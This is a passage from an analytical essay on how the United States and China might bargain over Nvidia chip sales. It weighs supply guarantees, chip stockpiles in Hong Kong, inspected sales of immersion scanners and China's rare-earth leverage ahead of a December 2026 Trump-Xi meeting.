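A supply guarantee lasting several years would raise p, if China believed it. Trump can promise licences only until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress may restrict him before then. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China that the door "must be slammed shut" and the key thrown away. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she was working to pass new limits this year. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix 2026) records both statements. Beijing would place little value on a guarantee that Republicans and Democrats might both cancel.

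A contract could make cancellation expensive. Nvidia might accept payment in advance and owe a large refund if deliveries stopped, or the US government might deposit money that China could claim if Washington cut off sales for political reasons. Neither would replace the chips, and Congress would be unlikely to approve the second. But even a modest improvement would help. Raising the chance that sales continue each year from 80 to 90 per cent nearly doubles the chance that they last five years.

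China would also want to know which chips the guarantee covered. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) is his written testimony to the same committee, in which he said America should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. The seller with the most to gain from Chinese orders is therefore proposing that China stay behind permanently. Chinese AI companies might accept that, since an older chip is better than none, but the Party would find it harder to defend after calling for decisive breakthroughs.

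A stock of chips in China would protect the buyer even if the United States broke its promises, much as fuel reserves protect nuclear buyers. But chips make a poor reserve because they lose value in storage. If new chips do 40 per cent more work for the same money each year, a stored H200 is worth about a third of its original price after three years, whereas enriched uranium would still fuel the same reactor. China would do better to install the chips at once and keep spare capacity. For Washington, this would be a larger sale that gives up leverage in return for China's confidence.

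The chips in Hong Kong are already close to being such a stock, though they lose value the longer they sit there. They are on Chinese territory, and Beijing could let them into the mainland without Nvidia making any more. Nvidia would first have to sell those it still owns, which its halt prevents for now. If Beijing did admit large numbers, that would make it more plausible that it had been waiting for better terms or a greater need.

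Beijing's industrial planners want looser controls on tools for older chips, because China needs foreign immersion scanners to expand its production of 28-nanometre chips. But those scanners would also help Huawei the most, because SMIC uses the same kind for its 7-nanometre chips, and fewer than 70 might be enough for its planned fivefold expansion. Dry scanners and simpler etching machines would be safer to offer, but Beijing would value them less because China can already buy many of them and its own toolmakers are learning to make them.

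One compromise would be to sell immersion scanners only to factories that let ASML's technicians stay on site and check how the machines are used. A Chinese factory would get equipment it needs, and the Dutch government would find out if someone moved a scanner to an advanced line. This arrangement would face strong opposition in both Washington and Beijing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead, and the MATCH Act would forbid the sales. Beijing, for its part, would have to accept foreign inspectors inside its chip factories.

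### Rare earths as security

China could also protect itself against a chip cut-off by threatening to withhold materials that the United States needs. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates that The Straits Times cites, and it dominates the processing of rare earths for magnets. If Washington knows that stopping chip sales would stop the supply of magnets to American factories, it has a reason to keep selling chips even without a treaty or a promise that China trusts.

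In 2025 Chinese restrictions on rare earths helped persuade Washington to drop its controls on chip-design software and, by Lutnick's account, its ban on the H20. The threat of such restrictions did not prevent the rule on rented computing in November 2026. Beijing responded by extending its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony several days before the suspension was due to lapse. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the trade truce, but "retains a re-escalation switch" if Washington goes further.

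Using the threat would also end the truce, which protects China from higher tariffs. The threat is less convincing against any one of tariffs, tool controls or chip bans when it has to deter all three. Washington might reasonably expect to get away with a small restriction on chips, as it did in November.

China's leverage may also shrink, because the United States does not want to remain a buyer either. China has its own version of the partial bargain in rare earths. It sells magnets but since 2023 has banned exports of the technology for making them and for separating rare earths. Washington did not accept this, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years and backed a new magnet factory. American manufacturers kept buying Chinese magnets in the meantime.

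The United States has a longer record than China of favouring open markets, yet it has bought magnets from a supplier it distrusts while building the capacity to make its own. China has reacted to Nvidia in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, since a magnet factory is much easier to build than an EUV scanner, but it would be surprising if Beijing were more willing than Washington to stay dependent.

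The next chance to change the terms is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year. As of 4 December, neither government had announced a proposal on chip sales or tool controls. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German report for investors, expects trade, AI regulation and Taiwan to be on the agenda, with tariffs as a possible outcome. Several parts of the truce, including China's suspension of its rare-earth controls, expire on 10 January 2027.

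Both sides have been adding measures they could trade away in negotiations. HK01 reports that Washington has proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and threatened to raise it to 40 per cent if trade talks fail. China will begin requiring export licences for some walking robots and their parts on 29 December. The two presidents could extend the truce in Miami without mentioning the H200, which they apparently did not mention in Shenzhen either. Whether the NDRC approves more imports afterwards would be a better sign of Beijing's intentions, but it can do so only if Nvidia starts shipping again.
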